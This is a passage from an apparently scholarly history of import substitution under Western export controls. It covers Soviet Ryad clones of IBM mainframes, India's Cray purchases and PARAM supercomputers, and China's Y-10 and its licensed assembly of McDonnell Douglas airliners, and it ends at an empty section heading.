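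The main novelty for Soviet designers was the eight-bit byte, the group of binary digits that stands for one character. The BESM-6 used six bits per character, which allowed only 64 characters, too few for capital and small letters in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Eight bits allowed 256 and made it possible to exchange data with IBM machines. Soviet programmers also found that System/360 programs needed between a third and two thirds as much memory as similar BESM-6 programs, an advantage in a country short of computer memory.

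The Ryad computers copied IBM's architecture but little of IBM's design below that level. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) found that no Ryad model exactly reproduced any IBM model. Most System/360 computers carried out each instruction by running a stored sequence of smaller steps, called a microprogram. Ryad's circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microprograms were practically useless in them, and the Soviets had to write their own. The CIA suspected that an attempt to use IBM's microprograms directly had caused early failures of the first model, the ES-1020. The chips were closer copies of a Texas Instruments series, which Soviet factories tried to reproduce exactly before production problems led them to alter the circuits.

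The operating systems followed IBM's so closely that their commands and messages stayed in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary at hand. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate this software as IBM had taken to write it.

Time traced Ryad's origins to a System/360 that Soviet intelligence had apparently stolen in West Germany in the late 1960s. This is doubtful because Levin's team was already at work by February 1967. The CIA concluded that published and proprietary technical information had helped the designers more than studying IBM hardware had.

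### Dividing the work

The Soviet Union and five allies set up a joint commission for the project in 1969. Minsk designed the ES-1020 with Bulgarian participation and Yerevan the ES-1030 with Polish participation, while Moscow took on the large ES-1050 and East Germany the ES-1040. The Soviet side was also responsible for the software overall, though it worked largely from East German material. Bulgaria started building 14 factories, partly because it hoped to export to the Soviet Union.

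Hungary built a small computer under a French licence, and Czechoslovakia insisted on features of the ICL and Siemens machines. As a result, neither country's model was fully compatible with the rest of the Unified System, though the planners called both part of it.

M. E. Rakovskiy, the Soviet planning official who chaired the commission, told the press that the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. According to a planning report of January 1972, about 10,000 people worked in development, 6,000 of them Soviet. Rakovskiy's figure presumably included everyone at the 70 plants involved.

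### Output, speed and lag

Przhijalkovskiy gives these speeds for the first four models:

| Model | Design center | Completed | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 1971 | 20,000 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 1972 | 70,000 |
| ES-1040 | Karl-Marx-Stadt, East Germany | 1973 | 250,000 |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | 1973 | 450,000 |

The pilot project included a model that would perform 500,000 operations per second, which the planners rated equal to the BESM-6. The ES-1050, which grew out of that model, was slightly slower, so the fastest of the first clones was probably no faster than the Soviet-designed BESM-6 of five or six years earlier.

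Production started badly. In 1971 the plan called for 20 ES-1020s, and the factory made five. In 1972, machines with integrated circuits were 2% of Soviet computer output. Six ES-1020s delivered that year to the instrument-building ministry stood idle because they had come without software, and so did one at the Institute of Space Research. The ES-1020 cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, a faster Soviet-designed machine.

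The headline figure for 1971 did not show the program's shortfalls. Planners reported that factories had shipped computing equipment worth 879 million rubles, or 114% of target, but much of the excess came from parts that factories supplied to one another and from small calculating machines outside the plan. Bodrova and colleagues also found agencies blaming one another for the shortfalls, so any single ministry's report is poor evidence about the program.

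Most of the expansion that ministers ordered in 1967 did not happen. The target was 24,300 computers by 1975, with 40 new factories and 56 rebuilt ones. By June 1969 the Party's defense industry department had reported that the state had promised 2.8 times as much money as it had provided. The instrument-building ministry expected 12 computer plants in one five-year plan. In early 1971 three were nearing completion, and planners had dropped six. An undated CIA memorandum, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, put Ryad at least three years behind schedule. *A Tale of the Mirror World* estimates that the bloc produced about 5,000 Ryad machines in the first five years, and never more than a third of its yearly target.

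In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and it expected the gap to grow. Its analysts thought that bloc users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

### Was copying a mistake?

Sulim later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello quotes him to argue that the government tied Soviet progress to its adversaries and drove good people out of the field. Bodrova and Kalinov call the chosen plan the least promising of the options. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, presents the history from the side of the native designers, including Rameev. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy, who defend the decision, built their careers on Ryad, so neither side is neutral. Sulim's remark is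 also weak support for native design, because he had wanted to build on ICL's or Siemens's machines.

The East German ES-1040 is the best evidence that the IBM architecture was not to blame for the Soviet machines' problems. It used the same architecture as the Soviet models, and almost all its parts were Soviet or East German. Yet its workmanship was close to Western standards, it ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and it was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM equivalent, the 360/50. The Soviet ES-1050 used fast circuits that overheated and 12-layer circuit boards, where American designers seldom used more than four layers. Some ES-1050s hardly worked for long periods after installation.

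Shortages also held back the native machines. Factories shipped the Minsk-32 in its minimum configuration because they couldn't make enough peripherals. They built 17 BESM-6s in 1971, with half the memory users were asking for. Chips for Ryad arrived six to eight months late and cost far more than on the world market, so the allies used American, French, West German and Japanese ones. A native family of computers would have needed the same chips from the same factories, and its designers would have faced the same budget cuts.

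Customer service was also poor. Another CIA memorandum describes Soviet computers sitting idle for months because nobody could program them. Breakdowns were frequent, manuals were unreliable, and producers did not teach customers programming, problems that a different instruction set would not have solved.

But copying had drawbacks. An imitator cannot start until the original is on sale, so every generation is delayed, and slow factories lengthen the delay. The CIA found that the Soviets had made no significant improvements to IBM's operating systems and had failed at large civilian software projects. Its analysts blamed this partly on a shortage of good systems programmers and a poor understanding of why IBM had built its software as it did. Young programmers found the translation work tedious. The bloc was learning to reproduce software while getting little practice in designing it.

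Copying IBM mainframes did not ruin a viable Soviet computer industry. Most of the demand was for data processing in ministries and factories, where the Soviet Union had incompatible machines, little software, and no industry that could have served those users. It did have a small viable industry in scientific computing, which suffered more from lost attention than from closure. The BESM-6 stayed in production, and the armed forces kept their own separate computer projects. Archives cannot show what a well-funded native family of computers would have achieved, because the government never funded one.

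### Western machines alongside the clones

Western controls were already loosening while the engineers argued. By 1967 IBM had sold older computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1968 Britain rejected American proposals to tighten the limits on computers. In 1969 Congress passed an Export Administration Act that favored more trade with the East, partly because American firms complained of losing business to European rivals. The reopening was conditional, and Cappiello notes that a seller might have to limit a machine's capacity, collect regular reports on how the buyer used its processor time, and track requests for spare parts.

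ICL, which had lost the contest to be the model for Ryad, now sold the Soviets finished machines. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reported the sale of four System 4 installations for nearly $5.7 million. The Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow had a large System 4, the 4-70, which ran the Soviet chess program Kaissa at the 1974 world computer chess championship. The 4-70 dates from about 1968, but the Chess Programming Wiki's *ICL 4-70* gives its speed as 368,000 instructions per second, roughly that of the largest Ryad models of 1973. Control Data sold a mainframe to the nuclear research center at Dubna in the early 1970s. Time reported that Aeroflot bought two American Univac 1106 computers in 1975, for about $5 million each, to handle reservations on its international flights.

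These purchases were small. At the official exchange rate, the four ICL systems cost about 5 million rubles, or 0.6% of the output that Soviet factories reported for 1971. The Soviet Union imported computers for a few demanding users and supplied nearly everyone else with Ryad machines. Limited foreign currency and export licences kept it that way. The journalist Ivan Berenyi described an enormous Soviet demand for powerful computers and ICL's difficulty in getting licences to export them.

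Some imported IBM computers helped the Soviet bloc develop its Ryad copies. The Soviets' legally bought IBM computers entitled them to join SHARE, the IBM users' group that exchanged programs. A Czechoslovak institute tested the operating system for a new Ryad model on an IBM 370/125. These imports may therefore have displaced almost none of the bloc's own computer development, or even increased it.

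Soviet officials worried that Western computers would displace the bloc's own machines in Eastern Europe. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, who directed the bloc's coordination center for computing, complained to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev about Western firms. IBM had offered Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s with a guarantee, at a quarter of their original price, and help selling Czechoslovak goods in third countries. ICL was telling the Czechoslovaks and Poles that Moscow preferred to work with ICL. IBM's offer resembles the strategy of selling cheaply to take orders from a rival's program, though IBM may only have been clearing old stock. Frolov was also asking for more authority, so he had reason to make the threat sound serious.

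The government's spending does not fit the insurance model well. It made the big cut to the computer program in 1968 and 1969, before these imports, when relations with the West were getting worse and a government using the program as insurance would have spent more.

### Refused again, then freely available

The American government began refusing prominent sales before the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1977 it blocked the sale of a Control Data Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service. In July 1978, after the trials of Soviet dissidents, President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of a Univac computer to the news agency TASS, which was preparing for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. After the invasion in December 1979, Carter suspended licences for advanced technology, and CoCom's members largely stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World*,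 Western firms could sell the bloc personal computers with 8-bit processors but not 16-bit ones.

The bloc could absorb the new controls in ordinary data processing, since it already made its own machines. Chips were harder because Soviet engineers could often get the drawings for a newer Western processor, but their factories lacked the equipment to manufacture it, and the controls covered that equipment. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) added that the Soviets lagged in computer-aided design and manufacturing, partly because they were short of good computers. The Soviets had also asked IBM for a blanket licence to use its newer operating software for the second generation of Ryad, but did not get one.

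CoCom eased its computer rules substantially in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year. Bodrova and colleagues write that the Ryad machines began to go out of service in the 1990s, which counts here as a return to imports. The clones would probably have declined even without the reopening, because Western personal computers were taking over much of the work of mainframes everywhere by then and the Russian state could no longer pay for its electronics industry. Compatibility with IBM software may have sped up the decline, because users of the clones could move to real IBM mainframes with less rewriting of their programs than BESM-6 users could.

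## Documentary evidence on India's supercomputers before and after the Cray sale

Popular accounts of India's supercomputers say that the United States refused to sell India a machine for weather forecasting, so Indian engineers built their own. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the government laboratory that built the Indian machine, gives the same account. Its slide deck *Supercomputing in India* presents a planned American purchase in the mid-1980s, then a sale "denied", then the founding of C-DAC in 1988.

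India signed a contract for an American supercomputer in May 1988, three months before C-DAC's launch. The machine, a weaker model than India had requested, was in New Delhi a year later. A second machine, meant for a research institute in Bangalore, was never delivered. Unlike the Soviet Union, India was buying an import and paying for a domestic substitute at the same time, almost from the start. Treating the two deals as a single refusal obscures this difference.

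### The machine the United States would release

A supercomputer is one of the fastest machines of its day for scientific calculation. A weather service can use one to model the monsoon, and a weapons designer can use the same machine to simulate a nuclear explosion and run fewer physical tests. In the mid-1980s only American and Japanese firms made supercomputers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed on a plan for controlling exports, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). India worried American officials because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

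Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Ronald Reagan signed a memorandum on advanced technology in 1985, and Indian officials treated the supercomputer sale as a test of it. Talks then stalled for a year over how the Americans would guard the machine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the Americans had apparently stopped insisting on operating the computer themselves and on surprise inspections. India also wanted a recent model, and N. Seshagiri, who headed the government's computer development, said it would not pull what the Americans were throwing away out of the "garbage pit".

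Reagan approved the sale in a letter that reached Gandhi on March 25, 1987, and is now in the National Security Archive (1987). He called the safeguards package a satisfactory basis for exporting a supercomputer but did not name a model. Two days later an Indian official, asked about reports that the offer was for a weaker machine, told Reuters that if so the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but the United States would release only the single-processor X-MP/14.

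India accepted the smaller machine that October, days before Gandhi was due in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and reported a second agreement with guidelines for future computer exports. On November 12 a member of the Rajya Sabha, parliament's upper house, asked whether American reluctance had forced India to take an inferior machine. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, replied that Washington did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable", but that the X-MP/14 used identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, 1987). Gandhi had been less satisfied in private. In a letter to Reagan a month earlier, also in the National Security Archive, he wrote that he hoped the model would soon be upgraded "to fully meet our requirements".

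The letter also helps explain why India took the machine. It described the supercomputer and the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was developing with American help, as projects of "special symbolic status". In remarks ThePrint reported decades later, the meteorologist Jagdish Shukla complained that the Americans had sold India "a very ordinary computer" at full price. He had heard that India accepted it to secure other technology agreements. This explanation is secondhand, but the letter is consistent with it.

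In August the government told the Rajya Sabha (1988) that it had signed the contract with Cray Research on May 5. The machine went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the guards had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for surface-to-surface missiles and for the Light Combat Aircraft, a project Reagan had offered to support.

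### The second Cray

In May the government told the Rajya Sabha (1989) that it was planning a comparable machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built one, gave it serial number 1205 and waited for an export licence.

The Institute was a harder buyer to approve than a weather centre because its researchers studied stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, opposed the sale and similar sales to Israel and Brazil in The Washington Post (1990). He argued that inspections would not help, because the calculations for airflow around an aircraft are basically the same as those for a missile. An inspector could therefore read every job on the machine and still not know its purpose. He wrote that the Commerce and State departments wanted the sales, the Pentagon had dropped its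 earlier opposition, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was resisting with help from the Department of Energy.

*Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that India refused an American proposal to station Cray employees at the Institute. The two sides argued over safeguards for two years. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that India withdrew in December 1992. The $10 million computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where the company used its insides to test replacement parts for other machines. No one else would buy it because its technology was by then eleven years old. The Bush administration had never settled its internal dispute over the sale, and India withdrew before Washington had to refuse it.

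### How C-DAC built PARAM

C-DAC dates from the same months as the first Cray deal. In February, with the Cray contract still under negotiation, the government told the Rajya Sabha (1988) that a center for advanced computing in Pune would cost 37 crore rupees (370 million) over three years. It had already opened a project office and had consulted no foreign company. The question referred to a ministerial answer of November 19, 1987, so the plan was public within weeks of India's agreeing to take the smaller Cray. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a mid-1990s survey by Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Institute, gives two motives for the program, delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. It does not list an American refusal to sell as a motive, though American controls caused the delays.

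Patnaik converts the budget for India's own program to about $12 million, while Auerbach gives $10 million and says a Cray cost the same. Both figures seem to use the exchange rate of the early 1990s, after the rupee had lost more than half its value. At the 1988 rate of roughly 14 rupees to the dollar, the budget was worth about $27 million, so India was planning to spend more on its own program than on the Cray.

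C-DAC chose parallel processing, which divides a calculation among many processors that work at the same time and pass intermediate results to one another. Engineers can build a fast machine this way from cheap chips, but it comes near its full speed only if the processors seldom have to wait for each other's results.

The team started almost from scratch and showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990. In August 1991 it delivered the full machine, the PARAM 8000, with 256 processors. The work took more than 300 staff-years and produced over a million lines of software, and Patnaik reports that it finished on time and within budget.

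C-DAC designed everything except the chips. The processors were transputers, made by the British company Inmos with built-in links for joining many of them. Dasgupta, a former deputy director at India's space agency, notes in the Geospatial World essay *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* that the transputers' British origin put them outside the American embargo.

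Each transputer could in theory perform 4.25 million calculations a second, which gave the 256-processor machine a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. Real programs ran at 100 to 200 million. By early 1992 C-DAC had decided that the transputer was too weak, and it switched to the i860, a processor from the American company Intel. Sixteen i860s did as much useful work as 256 transputers. American controls were keeping complete supercomputers from Indian laboratories, but C-DAC could still buy a fast American chip and build a computer around it.

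In March 1993 Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. That figure is probably a ratio of theoretical peaks, since Halan gives a peak of 6 gigaflops for that PARAM. Real programs reached only a fraction of that speed. The PARAM had a firmer advantage in price, at about $350,000 against $10 million for a basic Cray.

Other Indian laboratories also built parallel machines. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had the first, Flosolver, working in 1986, before the US government had made any decision about the Cray. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, built Anupam in 1992. The defense ministry's ANURAG group began PACE in August 1988 to help design aircraft. All three machines used foreign, mostly American, processors.

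### American machines return

The United States loosened its export controls quickly after the second Cray deal collapsed. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the export-control threshold for supercomputers from 195 million to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, and it relaxed the rules again in 1995. Johnston attributes the changes to industry lobbying and to technical progress, which had given ordinary desktop machines the speed of 1980s supercomputers. PARAM may have added to the sense that controls were pointless, but the rules covered many countries, and American firms were complaining mainly about European and Asian competitors.

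The Institute in Bangalore lost its Cray in December 1992. By 1994, IBM had installed a supercomputer there under a Commerce Department licence, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). Two upgrades in 1997 raised its speed from 1.4 billion to 5.8 billion operations a second. IBM had no licence for the upgrades, and US customs opened an investigation. Digital Equipment Corporation had also shipped the Institute a supercomputer under licence in 1996. The article argues for tighter controls, but its dates and speeds for the IBM machine come from an IBM spokesman.

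Cray returned to the Indian market in 1996 as part of Silicon Graphics. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, objected. He told Martin and Raghuram that Europeans used their own supercomputers and the Americans kept Japanese machines out, so he saw no reason for India to let Cray in. He also thought the Americans wanted to stop an Indian industry from developing. That would be a case of a supplier selling to take orders away from a rival, but Bhatkar's only evidence of intent was the timing, and a company with a new product and a newly open market would have reason to sell anyway.

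C-DAC had reason to worry about orders. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) counted 20 PARAMs sold in India and four abroad, two in Russia and one each in Canada and Germany. Three years later, Martin and Raghuram counted 30 in total, still with four abroad. If the two counts used the same definition, C-DAC had sold only six more machines, all in India, and most of the slowdown came before Cray's return. C-DAC had also lost several key engineers to Silicon Graphics.

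Even the nuclear laboratory that had built Anupam was planning to buy a Cray. H. K. Kaura, head of its computer division, said that Anupam would have to be modified for the laboratory's high-speed jobs. The weather center also wanted a newer Cray. Two years earlier, the government had asked the aerospace laboratory to build a Flosolver as a standby for the center's old Cray, at a cost of 5 million rupees compared with 200 million for the Cray, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). Engineers had also adapted some of the center's forecasting programs to run on PARAM, Flosolver and Anupam.

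Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version of the forecasting program, said that it gave inexact results and ran at unstable speeds. He likened the Cray to a product and PARAM to a prototype. Bhatkar answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Bhasin had by then left C-DAC for Silicon Graphics, and neither witness was neutral, but they agreed that PARAM's users had to adapt their own programs and that the forecasters' programs were written for Crays. The forecasters had been using a Cray since 1989, so the import India did receive had tied them to American machines.

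C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, predicted that once the laboratories had their Crays, they would neglect their own designs, and the Americans would then probably refuse to sell them the next model.

### After the nuclear tests

In November 1997, after American supercomputers had turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress tightened the rules for selling to a group of countries that included India. American companies had to notify the government before shipping a supercomputer to these countries, and any federal agency could object within ten days. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law barred the sale to India of goods that the Commerce Department controlled.

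The PARAM 10000, which C-DAC had unveiled shortly before the tests, could perform 100 billion operations a second, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998). That was a big advance on earlier PARAMs, but only a tenth of C-DAC's own target for 1998. In August 1999 Rediff reported that the government would give twelve PARAM 10000s to universities and other institutions, with the Institute in Bangalore among the first to get one.

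The insurance model in the theory section predicts that a state will spend more on its own computers after a new denial. The twelve machines fit that prediction only loosely, because C-DAC had designed the PARAM 10000 before the tests and the government's stated purpose was to train people in parallel processing. India's behavior in 1987 fits less well. Natwar Singh told parliament that year that regular consultations would keep American exports in step with India's growing capability, and Gandhi was hoping for a quick upgrade. If they expected easier access, insurance was a weak reason to spend more on C-DAC than on the Cray. Ministers may have been more doubtful in private.

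India's weather service kept buying American computers during this period. Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000) records that members of parliament asked in April 2000 about a delayed American supercomputer for the forecasters, and that the government replied only that nobody had broken the contract.

### Imported weather machines and PARAMs for universities

C-DAC reached its 1998 target of a trillion operations a second by 2003, but by then it was losing ground. CIOL's *The supercomputer commodity*, from the late 2000s, found eight Indian installations on the Top500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. None was Indian-made, and six came from IBM.

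In April 2015 the government started the National Supercomputing Mission, with 4,500 crore rupees for seven years, and put C-DAC and the Institute in charge of it. The mission mainly serves universities and research institutes. By September 2026 it had installed 40 machines totaling 68 petaflops, or 68 million billion calculations a second, according to IANS's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Three machines added since the previous November accounted for 29 of those petaflops. The mission was still well behind its target, which Drishti IAS, an exam-coaching service, gives as 90 petaflops by March 2026. The Institute received a 3.3-petaflop PARAM in 2022, thirty years after its Cray deal failed.

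The weather service buys its computers separately, and it went back to Cray. R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers* describes two machines with a combined peak of more than six petaflops. One runs the daily forecasts at the same national center that received the X-MP/14. In November 2024, five of the six Indian computers on the Top500 belonged to weather institutes, according to Lok Sabha's *National Supercomputing Mission* (2024). Those five had a combined peak of about 25 petaflops, compared with 32 for all 33 machines the mission then had.

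Ministers have given parliament two different accounts of how much of the PARAM supercomputers is Indian. The 2024 answer said that the newest ones, called PARAM Rudra, were designed, developed and manufactured "entirely within the country". A year later, Lok Sabha's *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025) stated more precisely that C-DAC designed the servers and two Indian companies manufacture them, but that the processors and accelerators come from firms such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The government was still "contemplating" an Indian processor for the mission's next phase.

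C-DAC has also developed the system software and Trinetra, the network that links the servers. The government's Press Information Bureau reported in 2025 that C-DAC had successfully tested Trinetra in a one-petaflop PARAM and planned a faster version for a 20-petaflop one. Another coaching site, IAS Gyan's *India in Supercomputing*, puts the Indian share of the value at 30% in the mission's first phase and 40% in the next. Drishti IAS gives a more recent figure of 50% and expects over 70% by 2030. These shares can rise a long way even if every processor is still foreign. Patnaik's description of the first PARAM, in which only the chips were imported, is still roughly true 35 years later. A cutoff of American chips would therefore stop most new PARAMs as well as new Crays.

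### Did the denial create the capability?

In 1993 people with opposite interests agreed that American export controls had led India to build its own machine. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Milhollin said the policy of making a Cray hard to buy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. C-DAC's slides also attribute India's machine to the controls. This account suited all three, since Kjaer wanted looser controls, Milhollin wanted strict ones and C-DAC wanted credit.

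Flosolver was running before the Cray negotiations ended, and parallel machines made from ordinary chips were spreading in many countries, so India would probably have built some even without the American delay. The delay better explains the size and urgency of C-DAC, which grew from a small core team to 200 scientists and engineers in four years. The denial mattered most to users the Americans refused to sell to at all, such as the nuclear laboratory, which decided to build Anupam because it thought its computing needs were vulnerable.

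India's space agency needed to process satellite radar images, which took eight hours each on its existing computer. Dasgupta recalls that the American gatekeeper at the weather center effectively ruled out using the Cray there, so the agency worked with C-DAC, and an eight-processor PARAM cut the time to 40 minutes. Dasgupta dates this to after the 1998 tests, but Martin and Raghuram say that American security at the center ended in 1994, so it probably happened in the early 1990s. Dasgupta adds that better solutions, none of which needed anything under sanctions, later replaced PARAM for this work.

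The other reading, that users went back to imports as soon as they could, fits the weather service, which never really stopped importing, and the Institute, which had its IBM machine within two years. It also fits the late 2000s, when India's fastest computers were all foreign. But it does not explain why the PARAM line survived. C-DAC kept going because the government placed machines in universities and later paid for the mission, regardless of what the most demanding users preferred. India thus relied on both imports and its own program, with forecasters getting imported machines and most universities getting PARAMs with imported chips.

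## China's airliners, from the Y-10 to licensed production and the C919

India sustained its own computer design by using imported chips. China took longer to reach a similar arrangement with airliners. It designed a large jet in the 1970s but abandoned it, then spent more than a decade assembling an American one under licence. Since 2007 it has developed the C919, which has a Chinese airframe and Western engines. In 2025 the United States cut off the supply of those engines for over a month.

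### The Y-10 and the jets China could buy

China began work on the Y-10, a four-engined jet for 178 passengers, in August 1970, while the American trade embargo from the Korean War was still in force. More than 300 organizations in the aviation industry sent people to the project, according to 科技日报 (2015), the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. They modeled it on the Boeing 707, an American design of the 1950s. Richard Bitzinger, in RSIS's *China's C919 Airliner* (2021), calls the Y-10 "basically a clone", while AirlineReporter (2013), a site for aviation enthusiasts, describes its aerodynamics as similar to the 707's but not identical.

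The Y-10 first flew on September 26, 1980, and later made seven trips to Lhasa, one of the world's hardest airports to serve. By then China had been buying Western airliners for years. President Richard Nixon relaxed the embargo in 1971, and China soon bought ten 707s, as well as Trident jets from Britain. According to Key.Aero, the Y-10 also used Western technology. Its four engines were American spares for the 707s. For most of the 1970s, China imported airliners while developing its own, and reopened imports alone did not end the Y-10 project.

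Published dates for the end of the Y-10 project range from 1982 to 1985, mostly because they describe different stages. Work largely stopped in 1982, according to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2022) and the state broadcaster CGTN. Officials shelved the project in October 1983 because nobody would provide the 30 million yuan or so that further development needed. The prototype kept flying until February 1985, when the money for flights also ran out. SHINE's *China aviation history* gives only the 1985 date. The best single date is probably 1982, since work had largely stopped before officials shelved the project.

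The causes are less clear. CGTN says China's manufacturing capacity was too small for such a project, and SHINE refers to problems that needed foreign expertise. Both outlets are state-run, and their one-line summaries don't specify the problem.

The missing 30 million yuan does not explain much. It was worth about $15 million at the official exchange rate, less than the price of one new Western jet of the Y-10's size, and the government could have found the money if it had wanted the aircraft. Wu Xingshi, who sat on the expert committee for China's later large-aircraft program, told Science and Technology Daily that money was not the main problem. Wu blamed disagreement over whether China needed a large airliner and an industry that was not organized to bring one to market.

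Some accounts connect the Y-10 to the Gang of Four, the radical faction that fell from power in October 1976. AirlineReporter describes one of its members, Wang Hongwen, as a believer in a self-sufficient aviation industry. That connection may have lost the project support in Beijing, but it is a poor explanation for a halt in 1982, because the government paid for four more years of development after Wang's arrest and then for test flights.

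Bitzinger repeats a rumour that a badly loaded Y-10 would tip back onto its tail, and says people believed the aircraft was overweight and underpowered. Cheng Bushi and other Y-10 designers answer that it met its specification in test flights. Both sides could be right, because the specification had little to do with running an airline. Zhang Baoxin, an aviation specialist at the newspaper China Aviation News, says planners first wanted the Y-10 to carry national leaders on foreign visits. Nearly all the designers had worked on military transports and bombers, and they paid little attention to operating costs or heavy daily use.

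The Civil Aviation Administration of China, which both ran and regulated the country's airline service, was the obvious customer for the Y-10 but did not want it. Xinmin Weekly reports that the administration worried about safety and cost, and that the controls demanded too much physical effort from pilots for large-scale commercial service. According to an aviation museum's history, *45 years of China's first jet airliner, the Y-10*, Chinese carriers refused the aircraft because they could by then buy modern foreign jets. Aviation Week's *CHINA LEARNS SKILLS, CULTURE OF AIRFRAMERS* repeats an industry story that McDonnell Douglas, the American manufacturer, owed its later position in China to the Y-10's lack of buyers.

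The customer's refusal, together with a budget squeeze, is the most convincing of these explanations. Beijing was cutting spending across the economy in the early 1980s and gave priority to military aircraft, so an airliner without a buyer was easy to cut. Imports mattered because they gave the aviation authority something better to fly. Economic theory predicts a return to imports when the gap in quality is wide and the user is free to choose, as it was here.

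### Assembling American jets in Shanghai

From 1984 China's aviation industry signed agreements with McDonnell Douglas to assemble its jets of about 150 seats in Shanghai. The American company made parts in California and shipped them as kits, and Chinese factories were to make a growing share of the parts. The first Shanghai-built MD-82 appeared in 1986. The plant finished 35 MD-82s and two newer MD-90s, and five of the 37 aircraft went to the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration had extended McDonnell Douglas's production certificate to cover the work in Shanghai, which is good evidence that the workmanship met American standards.

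The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a deal for 40 more jets with final assembly in China. McDonnell Douglas promised to double the wheels on the main landing gear so that the jets could use China's poor runways. In 1994 the two sides agreed to assemble only 20 of the jets in Shanghai and build the other 20 at the company's plant in Long Beach. They signed the $1.6 billion contract for all 40 in July 1996.

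Five months later Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas and then decided to stop making the MD-90. China cancelled the Shanghai project in the summer of 1998, weeks after talks with Airbus about jointly developing a smaller jet had collapsed. The plant had parts for three aircraft. The first should have been ready in April, but workers had not begun final assembly because no Chinese airline had agreed to take it, according to Lewis, who covered the story for Flight International.

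Chinese officials blamed Boeing's takeover of McDonnell Douglas. "If Boeing cancels such a product, we can't produce it, either," one said in the Los Angeles Times' *China Drastically Scales Back Project to Build Boeing MD-90s*. That is a fair point, but it leaves out the lack of customers, and the 1994 cut came two years before the merger. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since an airline has little reason to order a model whose maker is about to drop it. The order for 20 jets from Long Beach went ahead, with nine already in service, so China kept the imported MD-90s and cancelled most of those it had meant to assemble at home.

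A licensee can lose its product without an embargo, which is the import risk in the theory section's models, because the licensor may change its plans or its owner. This happened with the MD-90, which no government blocked. China had no right to continue the program alone and no design of its own to fall back on.

Sources disagree about how much the factories learned. The South China Morning Post's *Why China is no closer to rivalling Boeing or Airbus* says there was little sign of local parts by 1997, while Science and Technology Daily says Chinese content reached about 70%. Both could be true if the 70% refers to the MD-90, because Lewis gives the same share as the plan for that model. Xian was to build the MD-90's wings and forward fuselage, Chengdu the nose, and Shenyang the tail. Only two of the 37 aircraft assembled in Shanghai were MD-90s, so most of the aircraft probably had a much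 lower Chinese share.

Wu judges that the program improved manufacturing and management but did not teach anyone to design an airliner. China learned to make parts to McDonnell Douglas's drawings, and could not independently sell the finished aircraft abroad. McDonnell Douglas thus avoided the "boomerang" in Choi's model, in which a licensee becomes the licensor's competitor. Liu Qianyou, a former head of the Shanghai factory, called the end of the program "very miserable", as several thousand workers lost their jobs and skilled people gradually left because there was no new project for them.

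In 1993 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a Chinese-owned design of at least 150 seats by about 2000, and officials approached South Korea, Singapore, Boeing and Airbus. The Airbus talks failed over technology transfer and price. By the end of 1998 China had neither its own airliner nor a licence to build anyone else's, which completed the return to importing large jets that had begun when the Y-10 stopped some sixteen years earlier.

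### The argument over the Y-10

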